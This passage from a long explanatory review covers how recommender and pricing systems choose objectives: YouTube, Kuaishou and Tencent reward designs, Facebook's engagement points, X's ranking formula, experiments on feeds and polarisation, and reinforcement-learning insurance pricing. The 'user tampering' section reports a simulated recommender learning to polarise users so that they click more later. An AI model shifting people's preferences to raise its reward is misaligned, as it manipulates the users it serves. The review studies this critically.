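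With fixed weights on the secondary rewards, one change to the model's architecture shifted a secondary objective by 13.15%. The new system adjusts the weights automatically to keep the score's correlation with each secondary reward at or above a set minimum on the randomly promoted videos. With these constraints, the same change shifted the objective by 1.46%. Staff still shape the objective by trial and error, tuning the constraint settings in live experiments.

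### Learning the weights at Kuaishou and Tencent

Two Chinese companies have deployed systems that keep the weighted sum and use reinforcement learning proper to choose the weights for each user and request. The action is a short list of weights, which is much easier to learn than a choice among millions of videos.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the short-video app Kuaishou tries to shorten the time until a user comes back. The state covers the user's age, gender, location and recent behaviour, along with the candidate videos. The action sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, on predictions of things such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest resulting scores. When the user reopens the app, the system receives a penalty equal to the length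 of the gap between visits. Rewards are not discounted within a visit, but the discount factor between visits is 0.95, so a gap ten visits later still counts about 60% as much as the next one.

This signal is slow and noisy. A user may stay away because of a holiday, and keen users return quickly whatever the app shows. Kuaishou therefore divides each gap between visits by a predicted gap and trains separate policies for more and less active users. To give the learner earlier feedback, it also rewards seconds watched and the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, and adds a bonus for unfamiliar states. A second estimator tracks these rewards, and the policy gives its estimate and the retention estimate a weight of 1 each.

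In a live test, Kuaishou randomly split users between this system and an automatic search for good weights. The difference grew for about 100 days and then settled. With this system, app openings were 0.45% higher, daily users 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seventh-day retention 0.063%. In a simulator built on public Kuaishou data, a simpler version reached a next-day retention of 0.601 when it looked several visits ahead and 0.596 when it considered only the next return. The full method's other techniques raised retention from 0.601 to 0.618, so they helped more than planning further ahead did.

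Tencent's system uses a reward closer to immediate behaviour. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems*, define it as

reward = w₁ × play time + w₂ × share of the video played + w₃ × likes + …

with further terms for responses such as shares and comments. The staff set these weights by analysing how each response related to a user's later time in the app. They are separate from the 12 ranking weights that the policy chooses, using the user's profile and responses to the last 500 videos. A statistical relation does not show that a response causes later use. People who comment a lot may simply be people who like the app.

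The policy learns from logs, and its algorithm keeps it close to weights already in the logs. To log a wider range of weights, Tencent gives some users random weights and others slightly altered versions of the best weights found so far. It retrains the model daily on three days of data.

In a month-long live test, the base version raised time in the app by 2.216% and the share of plays with a positive interaction by 9.118%, compared with Bayesian optimisation. A version with heavier reward weights on interactions raised them by 2.550% and 9.651%. Raising the weight on play time reduced interactions and barely increased time in the app. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a reward can lead the system to recommend longer videos.

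The baseline used the same ranking weights for everyone, so part of the gain could come from personalisation. An evolutionary method that personalised the weights without planning ahead increased app time by only 0.376%. This suggests personalisation alone does not explain the gain, though the methods also differed in other ways.

The offline estimates used a different scale, discounted reward per session. The main reinforcement learning methods ranked in the same order on these estimates as they did by their effect on app time. One algorithm did poorly in the estimates, and Tencent then kept it out of the live test. The estimates predicted interactions poorly. One method with a very low estimate lowered app time by 0.513% but raised the interaction rate by 16.061%.

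### Reading the published gains

A 0.85% increase in viewing is about 31 seconds more for someone who watches an hour a day, and 8.5 million more hours for every billion hours watched on a platform. Kuaishou's 0.2% gain adds 200,000 daily users for every 100 million. Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention as statistically significant in short-video apps. Large companies can detect such small effects because their tests are very large. Rawat reports that Meta measured a 0.17% gain from its advertising bidder over about 50 billion adverts shown. The gains are small partly because the older systems had usually been tuned for years.

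Adding up the successive gains from the REINFORCE recommender would be misleading. YouTube tested each version against the one before it, so the benefit of each change depended on what was already in place. Two changes may fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds little. The gains are also in different metrics, such as videos viewed and watch time. Adding gains from different pages is unsafe too, because in the test without lift, the Watch page's own figures improved while YouTube as a whole did worse.

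Companies also tend to launch the versions that performed best in tests, and some of those will have done well partly by chance. Published gains are therefore likely to be somewhat too high on average, particularly where the confidence interval is wide.

Every live result above comes from a paper written mainly by the platform's own employees, who decided what to publish. The papers mention failed methods mostly for comparison with the successful one. They don't show how many other attempts failed, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests. According to Rawat, the REINFORCE paper reports no explicit checks on safety, quality or diversity.

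### What "long-term satisfaction" measures

All these papers describe their aim as long-term value, satisfaction or retention. What they measure is mostly use of the service.

| System | Reward in training | Measure in live tests | Relation to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE recommender | Responses such as clicks and watch time | Watch time, videos viewed | Direct measures of usage |
| SlateQ | Engagement | Engagement | Direct measure of usage |
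| Learned Ranking Function | "User satisfaction on watches" | Long-term total of a satisfaction metric | Unclear, as the paper gives no formula |
| Kuaishou | Time until return, watch time, interactions | App openings, daily users, retention | Usage, counted mainly by visits |
| Tencent | Viewing and interactions, weighted by their relation to later app time | App time, interaction rate | Usage plus visible reactions |

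Chen and colleagues describe improving long-term satisfaction, but their main measure in live tests is watch time. Tencent's reward gives weight to likes and comments because these are associated with later time in the app, which is also what the test measures. The Learned Ranking Function's objective may be the furthest from usage, but Wu and colleagues refer to a 2021 paper for the definition of satisfaction, so their own results do not establish this.

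Kuaishou's return time differs substantially from watch time, because a short visit that brings the user back the next day can score better than a long one that leaves her tired of the app. Cai and colleagues state that retention reflects satisfaction, but they do not test this by asking users. People also reopen an app out of habit or boredom, and a user who found what she wanted may have no reason to return that day. Ranking by engagement can also have social effects that retention does not measure.

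### Session-level learning in 2026

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) extend YouTube's method to try to plan more accurately over a whole session. They use a public music dataset with five billion interactions. The state is the listening history and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played, and the discount factor is 0.9. The method multiplies the ratios for up to ten successive choices, whereas Chen and colleagues corrected only the current choice.

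All the results are offline estimates. A doubly robust estimate puts the new policy's reward per session at 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a model trained to predict the next track that a user will like or play in full. Correcting for one choice instead of ten gives 0.625. Other estimators also rank the new policy first but give it different values. Weighting the logs gives 1.468, which is implausible because the old policy actually earned 0.586. A learned model of user responses gives 0.540 and shows almost no difference between the two policies. Matveev and colleagues say that such estimates cannot fully replace A/B tests, and they plan to compare the two on a short-video platform.

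They also tried simulating several possible continuations of a session before recommending each track. Predicted reward rose with the number of simulations, but they used the same model of users to choose the tracks and to score the result. As they acknowledge, the increase is therefore not independent evidence that real listeners would be better served.

Matveev and colleagues argue that two recently deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning to match the rankings of an existing model rather than to maximise long-term reward. If so, their objectives depend on what engineers trained that model to predict.

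## The choice of engagement signals in content ranking

Social media feeds commonly rank posts with the kind of weighted sum that video platforms use. Here the sum combines the predicted chances of responses such as likes, replies and shares:

score = Σ weight × P(response)

Suppose post P has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post Q has a 4% chance of each. If likes and replies count equally, P scores 0.11 and Q scores 0.08, so P appears first. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, P scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and Q scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so Q appears first. The posts tie at 0.12 when a reply counts twice as much as a like, and Q appears first whenever a reply counts for more than that.

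The predictions of likes and replies are the same whatever weight the company gives each, so checking their accuracy would not help anyone choose the weights. The choice depends on whether the company prefers posts that many people like or posts that people answer. People who write the kind of post it prefers gain readers.

These feeds are live systems, but they rely on supervised prediction rather than reinforcement learning proper. The weights still serve much the same purpose as a reward, and staff can change them when business results are poor, as Facebook did in 2018.

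### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports that the company quickly planned a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, says the company also had a commercial motive, because staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

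Facebook gave points to each response and arranged the feed to encourage as many points as possible.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers were applied, a 1% chance of a significant comment counted as much as a 30% chance of a like. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments were classed as significant, they counted as much as 480,000 likes.

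*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports from internal documents that Facebook began giving emoji reactions five points in 2017, compared with one for a like. Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would show (Nieman Lab, 2021). One of the reactions was an angry face, so a post that made someone angry enough to click it earned five times as many points as a post she liked.

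The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had declined. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

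Publishers and politicians adapted to the points. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

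This evidence is suggestive but has no control group. Parties may blame an algorithm for a choice they would have made anyway, and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the ranking. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement carried by Canal Meio that Facebook had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula. But an ordinary A/B test could have missed the effect on parties and publishers. If a party turns negative, users in both halves of the test see its angrier posts, so comparing them shows little difference.

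Facebook's staff proposed several corrections. One was to reduce "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing the term for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

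Facebook also changed the weight on emoji reactions. At the last moment, staff dropped a 2019 proposal to lower it, but in 2020 Facebook cut it from five times the weight of a like to one and a half times, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. If the replies in the earlier example were emoji reactions, that cut would put post P back on top, by 0.115 to 0.10. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

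### X's published formula

Twitter, now called X, released much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and considered the engagement weights its most important part. No major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter had to publish the weights in a separate file because staff changed them often and stored them outside the code. It had already updated that file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

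Twitter's old formula penalized reports heavily. helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, gives weights of about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the author then engages with. A 0.1% chance of a report would therefore cancel out roughly a 0.5% chance of such a reply. helloai says the file with these weights was leaked, but Narayanan says Twitter published its formula.

Outsiders could not reproduce the feed even with the weights, because Twitter withheld the trained models and user data, citing privacy, as well as most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts. A higher score also does not increase a post's audience proportionally. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns that the audience for those posts could grow by less or more, depending on the post and on how users respond.

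Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to publish the current algorithm and repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X published the code on 20 January. The README file that accompanies the code lists one later update, dated 15 May (X, 2026).

The new system predicts 15 responses to each post with a model adapted from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The README gives the formula but not the values of the 15 weights, so a reader can't tell whether a reply counts one and a half times as much as a like, which would rank post P first, or five times as much, which would rank post Q first.

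The May update added a small pre-trained model and a script that runs retrieval and then ranking, so outsiders can see how the parts fit together. But the small model has only two layers and may not rank posts as the live one does. Without the production weights, outsiders could not learn the company's priorities even from the full model.

X also writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Features are the inputs a model uses to make its predictions. The weights are a separate matter, because data on what people do cannot determine how many likes a block should cancel.

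One of the 15 predicted responses is "dwell", or lingering on a post. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula because it apparently didn't count pauses while scrolling, since people can't help staring at some posts they would never choose to share. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues, whose audit is described below, list lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the ten kinds of engagement in that formula, so the older system may have counted long stops but not short pauses. The current weight for dwell is unpublished.

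### What users say they want

A feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking algorithm favors them, because the user follows angry people, or because the user enjoys reading such posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

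The table shows how the tweets selected by the algorithm differed from the chronological ones. The differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
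| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most informative for the choice of objective. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, so for political tweets, time spent conflicted with users' stated preferences.

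Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. It did this mostly by removing tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

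The simulation could choose only from twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could search all its posts for civil ones from the other political side, which users might welcome. Breaking ties against hostile tweets reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. The audit also covers only the first ten tweets on one occasion, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's US users overall.

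### Experiments on political attitudes

To find out whether ranking changes people's views, researchers have to change what those people see over a longer period. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and displayed it in a new order about three seconds later.

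The model scored each political post from zero to eight by counting how many of eight attitudes it expressed, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that scored at least four counted as polarising. After three days with an unchanged feed, participants spent a week in one of two parallel experiments. In one, the extension moved polarising posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, it inserted polarising posts that agreed with each treated participant's politics. Each experiment had a control group, and 1,256 people finished the study during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

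Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.11 points warmer than their controls (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes at the recent rate. Anger and sadness also shifted by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but the survey after the experiment no longer detected those effects. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports the same shift of more than 2 points, with no detectable difference between the parties.

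The random assignment makes this good evidence that such posts affect feelings in the short term, but weaker evidence of how the effect grows with the number of posts. The first treatment cut exposure by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. The inserted posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they agreed with the reader's politics, or the similarity may be chance, since both intervals are wide. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

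Earlier experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had found no comparable effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with the company replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users. These users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but after up to three months the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies of reshared posts and of like-minded sources also found no detectable effect on beliefs. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that Meta also funded the research.

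Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts that they expected to be polarising. Removing an algorithm from people who have used it for years also doesn't show how it affected them when they first started using it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching to the algorithmic feed and of switching away from it. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people, 76% of whom had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

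Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an overall index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, it made these users 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither switch changed party loyalty or feelings towards the other party.

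The accounts people followed may explain why starting to use the algorithmic feed had effects but leaving it did not. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. New users of the algorithmic feed began following a larger number of conservative activists. People who leave the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts they found through it, so their chronological feed includes those accounts' posts. The same process could explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram, although Gauthier and colleagues did not study those platforms.

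This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 people began on the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it, they may differ from other users in ways the survey did not record. The change in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. The results also come from one summer on X, under one owner and one version of the algorithm.

All these experiments vary individual users' feeds but don't change the supply of posts. So they can't detect the effect that Polish political parties described to Facebook, in which ranking changes what people write.

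### When changing the user raises the reward

A recommender that plans ahead can also increase engagement by changing what users want, so that they become easier to please later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*.

In a causal diagram of a recommender system, a recommendation can affect a user's interests, those interests affect what she clicks next week, and the clicks produce the reward. The system never observes her interests directly, but it can still learn that certain recommendations lead to more clicks later. This gives it an incentive to influence her interests if it can and if doing so raises the total reward. Under one definition, the system exploits this incentive only if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations left interests unchanged.

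The best choice of posts depends heavily on the horizon, the number of recommendations over which clicks are counted. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and that seeing eight right-wing posts would irritate her enough to raise her click rate on left-wing posts to 60%. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing posts yields 12 clicks on average. Showing eight right-wing posts first yields 0.8 clicks from those and 13.2 from the remaining 22, a total of 14. Over ten recommendations, showing the right-wing posts first yields only 2 clicks, compared with 4 from left-wing posts alone. A bandit algorithm ignores later effects, so it would have no reason to show the right-wing posts first.

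Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources 30 times for each user. They programmed users to become more partisan after seeing posts from the opposing side, and trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. For partisan users, it learned to test which side the user was on, then show mostly posts from the other side, and finally return to posts the user agreed with, which now earned more clicks. It did the same with partisan users it had not been trained on. It did not polarise centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to do so.

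A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the learner still ended up tampering each time they retrained it. The similar rewards also suggest that a company might give up little by ruling out tampering, at least in a setting this simple.

The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists, but not that one exists on a real platform, because the researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulated users. The evidence for that effect is mixed. According to Piccardi and colleagues, field experiments that increased exposure to the other party's content have found both decreases and increases in polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their model is highly simplified and does little to show how tampering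 would look in practice.

Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), model users' preferences explicitly and revise the system's objective to discourage shifts in them. Another proposal rewards the system for the clicks that a user's original preferences would predict, so it gains nothing by changing those preferences. But people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. If someone takes up politics after a local election, a system tied to her old preferences would keep serving her badly. Designers would need to distinguish changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, and Kasirzadeh and Evans consider that problem unsolved.

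Neither Kasirzadeh and Evans nor the field experiments document this kind of tampering in a live system. Gauthier and colleagues come closest, since they found that X's algorithm changed whom people followed and what they thought. But a ranking based on predicted responses can have such effects without planning them, just by showing posts that people engage with, some of which come from activists whom they then follow. X's 2026 formula includes the chance that a user will follow the author, so a positive weight on that term would favour such posts directly. Systems with longer horizons, such as those at YouTube and Kuaishou, would be better places to look for planned tampering, but their published tests measure usage, not whether users' preferences changed.

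### Engagement, surveys and bridging

The platforms have a reasonable case for treating engagement as a sign of value. People who come back to a service presumably get something from it, and their behaviour is easy to record. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X. Participants in the audit by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. Engagement also includes deliberate complaints, such as muting an author, which show what users want more clearly than a pause does. And Facebook's 2018 formula shows that a company can choose signals other than time spent, even when doing so reduces time spent.

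The weakness in the case for engagement signals is that people click for many reasons. Someone may comment on a post because it is false or insults them, and Facebook's points system could give that comment as many points as one thanking the author.

Asking people directly avoids some of that ambiguity, but platforms rarely have survey answers for a given user and post, so they would have to predict most of them from behaviour. Users who respond may differ from those who don't, and those who answer many questions get tired. Stated wishes can also conflict with a platform's social aims, as when users in the simulated feed kept the attacks on their opponents. Whether they conflict may depend on the groups involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced the bias in favour of people of the user's own race or religion.

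A company could instead penalise specific kinds of content, as Piccardi and colleagues did in a 2024 preprint. They found no statistically significant effect on engagement and argued that any loss would be small, but their sample was too small to rule out a drop that would matter to a company. Users who saw fewer polarising posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and platforms act on differences of a fraction of a percent. Someone also has to decide which attitudes to penalise, and a government or an owner with different views could choose very different ones.

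*Bridging-based ranking* leaves more of that judgement to users. It favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 90% of left-leaning readers and 20% of right-leaning readers approve of one post, while 50% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 55% against 50%. A ranking that uses the lower of each post's two figures would put the second post ahead, 50% to 20%. X applies a version of this idea in Community Notes, which shows a reader's note on a post only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate the note helpful.

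Applying bridging to a whole feed is harder. The company has to decide which division to bridge, and a formula designed around two American parties may work poorly in a country divided by language or religion. Broadly approved content is also not necessarily true or important. A minority's complaint about its treatment by the majority could score badly because the majority dislikes hearing it.

A bridging system would also have a data problem. In the sample that Gauthier and colleagues collected, conservative posts made up only 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds. The system would therefore have few Democratic reactions to most conservative posts, and those would come from the Democrats who were shown the posts by the existing algorithm. To learn what other Democrats think, it would have to show them posts they may well dislike.

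## Insurance pricing

An insurer can write down its objective more easily than a social media company can, because it can count profit in pounds. But a system that maximises profit may charge two people different prices for the same risk.

Insurers work out a quote in two steps. They first estimate how much a customer is likely to cost them, using details such as age, address and past claims. This is supervised prediction. They then decide how far above or below that cost to set the price, which depends on what rivals charge and how readily the customer would go elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (Young, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) takes the cost estimate as given and uses reinforcement learning only to set the price.

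Suppose two customers each cost £400 a year to insure. One is shopping for a new insurer, and the other's contract is due for renewal. The insurer can charge each of them £450 or £550.

| Customer | Price | Chance of a sale | Profit on a sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shopper | £450 | 0.10 | £50 | £5 |
| New shopper | £550 | 0.01 | £150 | £1.50 |
| Renewing customer | £450 | 0.95 | £50 | £47.50 |
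| Renewing customer | £550 | 0.85 | £150 | £127.50 |

A system rewarded for profit offers the shopper £450 and charges the renewing customer £550 because the renewing customer is less likely to leave. Better cost estimates would not close this gap, since the estimates for both customers are already right.

The best price also depends on how many years of profit the system counts. Suppose the insurer could also offer the shopper £380, and she would accept with probability 0.20. Over one year, this offer loses £4 on average. But if she joins and then behaves like the renewing customer, charging her £550 in the second year adds £127.50 in expected profit. Over two years, the £380 offer is worth 0.20 × (−20 + 127.50) = £21.50, compared with 0.10 × (50 + 127.50) = £17.75 for the £450 offer. A system that counts both years would therefore offer her £380, selling at a loss in the first year and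 recovering the money at renewal.

### Renewal prices and the retention limit

*Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (Krasheninnikova, Garcia et al., 2019) treats renewal pricing as a full reinforcement learning problem. Using data from the insurance division of BBVA, a Spanish bank, it compares maximising revenue alone with maximising revenue while keeping retention, the share of customers who renew, above a set level.

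The second objective makes the task a *constrained Markov decision process*, a sequence of decisions in which the system maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The decisions depend on each other because the limit applies to all customers together. If many people have already left after price rises, the insurer has less room to raise prices for the rest.

BBVA's data scientists had previously approached the same trade-off without reinforcement learning. BBVA AI Factory's *Pricing Strategy Optimization Considering Customer Sensitivity* (2016) describes simulating many sets of prices to find the highest revenue at each level of retention. Managers could then choose a point on the resulting curve, whereas with the constrained method they choose the minimum retention before the system learns its prices.

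A retention limit protects the insurer's customer numbers, but it can make prices less equal. Suppose half of the renewing customers behave like the one in the table. The other half are more likely to switch, staying with probability 0.90 at £450 and 0.40 at £550. If the reward is profit and there is no retention limit, the insurer charges everyone £550 and keeps 62.5% of them. If it must keep at least 85% and can set one price for each group, its best choice is to lower the price to £450 only for the likely switchers and still charge everyone else £550, which keeps 87.5%.

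Krasheninnikova and colleagues maximised revenue instead of profit. A revenue reward counts the whole premium, so losing a customer reduces it by more than it would reduce a profit reward. The expected revenue from each likely switcher is £405 at a premium of £450 but only £220 at £550, so the system would offer this group the lower price even without a limit.

Designers can also put equality between groups into the reward, as Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018) did in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*. They used Jain's index, which for two amounts x and y is

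(x + y)² / [2(x² + y²)]

The index is 1 when the two amounts are equal and falls towards 0.5 as one of them approaches zero. For prices of £450 and £550 it is 0.99, so the £100 gap would barely affect a reward that applied the index to prices. For the profit margins of £50 and £150 it is 0.80. The choice between prices and margins matters even more when customers carry different risks, because equal prices would then overcharge those who cost less to insure.

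The fairness experiment in BBVA AI Factory's *Adding fairness to dynamic pricing with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used simulated customers. Some were very sensitive to price, some barely reacted to it, and some, like buyers of luxury goods, were more likely to buy as the price rose. The learned prices balanced revenue against the differences between groups.

### Quotes on comparison websites

Many people in the UK buy home and motor insurance through price comparison websites, where they enter their details once and receive quotes from many companies. In *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues designed a contextual bandit for this market. The team included staff of the insurer esure and the consultancy Accenture.

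In one insurance dataset, customers accepted only about 2% of quotes, so a system that learned from sales alone would receive a reward of zero for about 98% of them. It would also have to quote without knowing rivals' prices, which insurers receive only weeks later and in aggregate. By then those prices may be out of date, since some insurers change theirs several times a week.

The reward is the customer's estimated first-year value (the premium minus the expected cost), or zero if the customer declines. Treetanthiploet and colleagues left out profits from later renewals because those profits are uncertain. This also removes the incentive to sell below cost now and recover the loss later, as in the £380 example.

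To get a more informative signal, the team first trained a model on past quotes to predict the chance of acceptance. They then replaced the actual result of each quote with

reward = predicted chance of acceptance × (price − expected cost)

In the opening example, a £450 quote to the shopper earns £50 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. With the new formula, the system receives £5 every time. The average is the same, but the system needs far fewer quotes to learn it.

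Training then takes place in a simulator. For each customer, the system picks one of about 600 multipliers, from 0.7 to 1.3, and applies it to a benchmark premium. The simulator supplies the market prices for that customer and calculates the reward. One part of the algorithm, the critic, learns to predict the reward for each customer and price. Another part, the actor, shifts towards prices with higher predicted rewards. The insurer can keep adding recent market prices to the simulator, so the system can adapt to the market without testing bad prices on real customers.

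For the experiment, Treetanthiploet and colleagues based the customers' behaviour on a pattern they found in real data from esure. What mattered most was how a quote compared with two figures: the average of the five cheapest offers and the average of the next five. They combined these into a score:

z = (quote − average of top 5) / (average of next 5 − average of top 5)

Nobody buys at a score of zero or more, and the chance of a sale rises as the score falls, up to a maximum of 20%. If the two averages are £500 and £540, a quote of £450 scores −1.25 and has a 5.8% chance of acceptance. With a cost of £400, its expected profit is £2.88, compared with £2.72 for a quote of £440 and £2.81 for one of £460.

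The team generated 35,000 artificial customers, each with 16 features such as age and credit risk, and kept 7,000 of them for testing. They compared their system with six others. It earned more than a bandit trained on sales alone, a random pricer, and three pricers that used noisy estimates of the market. Only a pricer with perfect information about customers and rivals did better. The random pricer lost money quickly, which helps explain why an insurer might not want to experiment freely with prices on a live website.

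These results show that the more informative reward speeds up learning in this simulator, but they are weaker evidence about real profits. The size of the advantage over the three market-based pricers depends on how much error the researchers gave those pricers, typically around 30%. The simulated customers also differed little in how they shopped. With rivals' prices fixed, age and credit risk had no further effect on whether someone bought, so the experiment cannot show which groups would pay more for being less willing to shop around.

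Treetanthiploet and colleagues also left out the limits an insurer would normally set, such as a target acceptance rate or a maximum number of customers of one type. They say a company could add these to the reward or adjust the final prices by a percentage. The reward has no term for fairness between groups.

Young and colleagues, who work at Accenture and the University of Cambridge, concentrated on the mix of customers. An insurer might want more young drivers, for example, or no more than 500 new customers in a week. Sunday's prices then depend on how many people bought from Monday to Saturday, so this is reinforcement learning proper. The state includes the current customer, the customers gained so far and the time. The system chooses a price between one and two times the expected cost, and its objective is

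total profit − λ × distance from the target mix

The distance runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the profit that the firm would give up to swap the worst possible mix for the best. Young and colleagues calculate the distance by taking the difference between the target and actual numbers in each category, dividing it by the larger of the two, and averaging the results. If the firm wants 100 young drivers and 200 homeowners but gets 80 and 250, the result for each category is 0.2, so the distance is also 0.2. With λ at £10,000, the penalty is £2,000.

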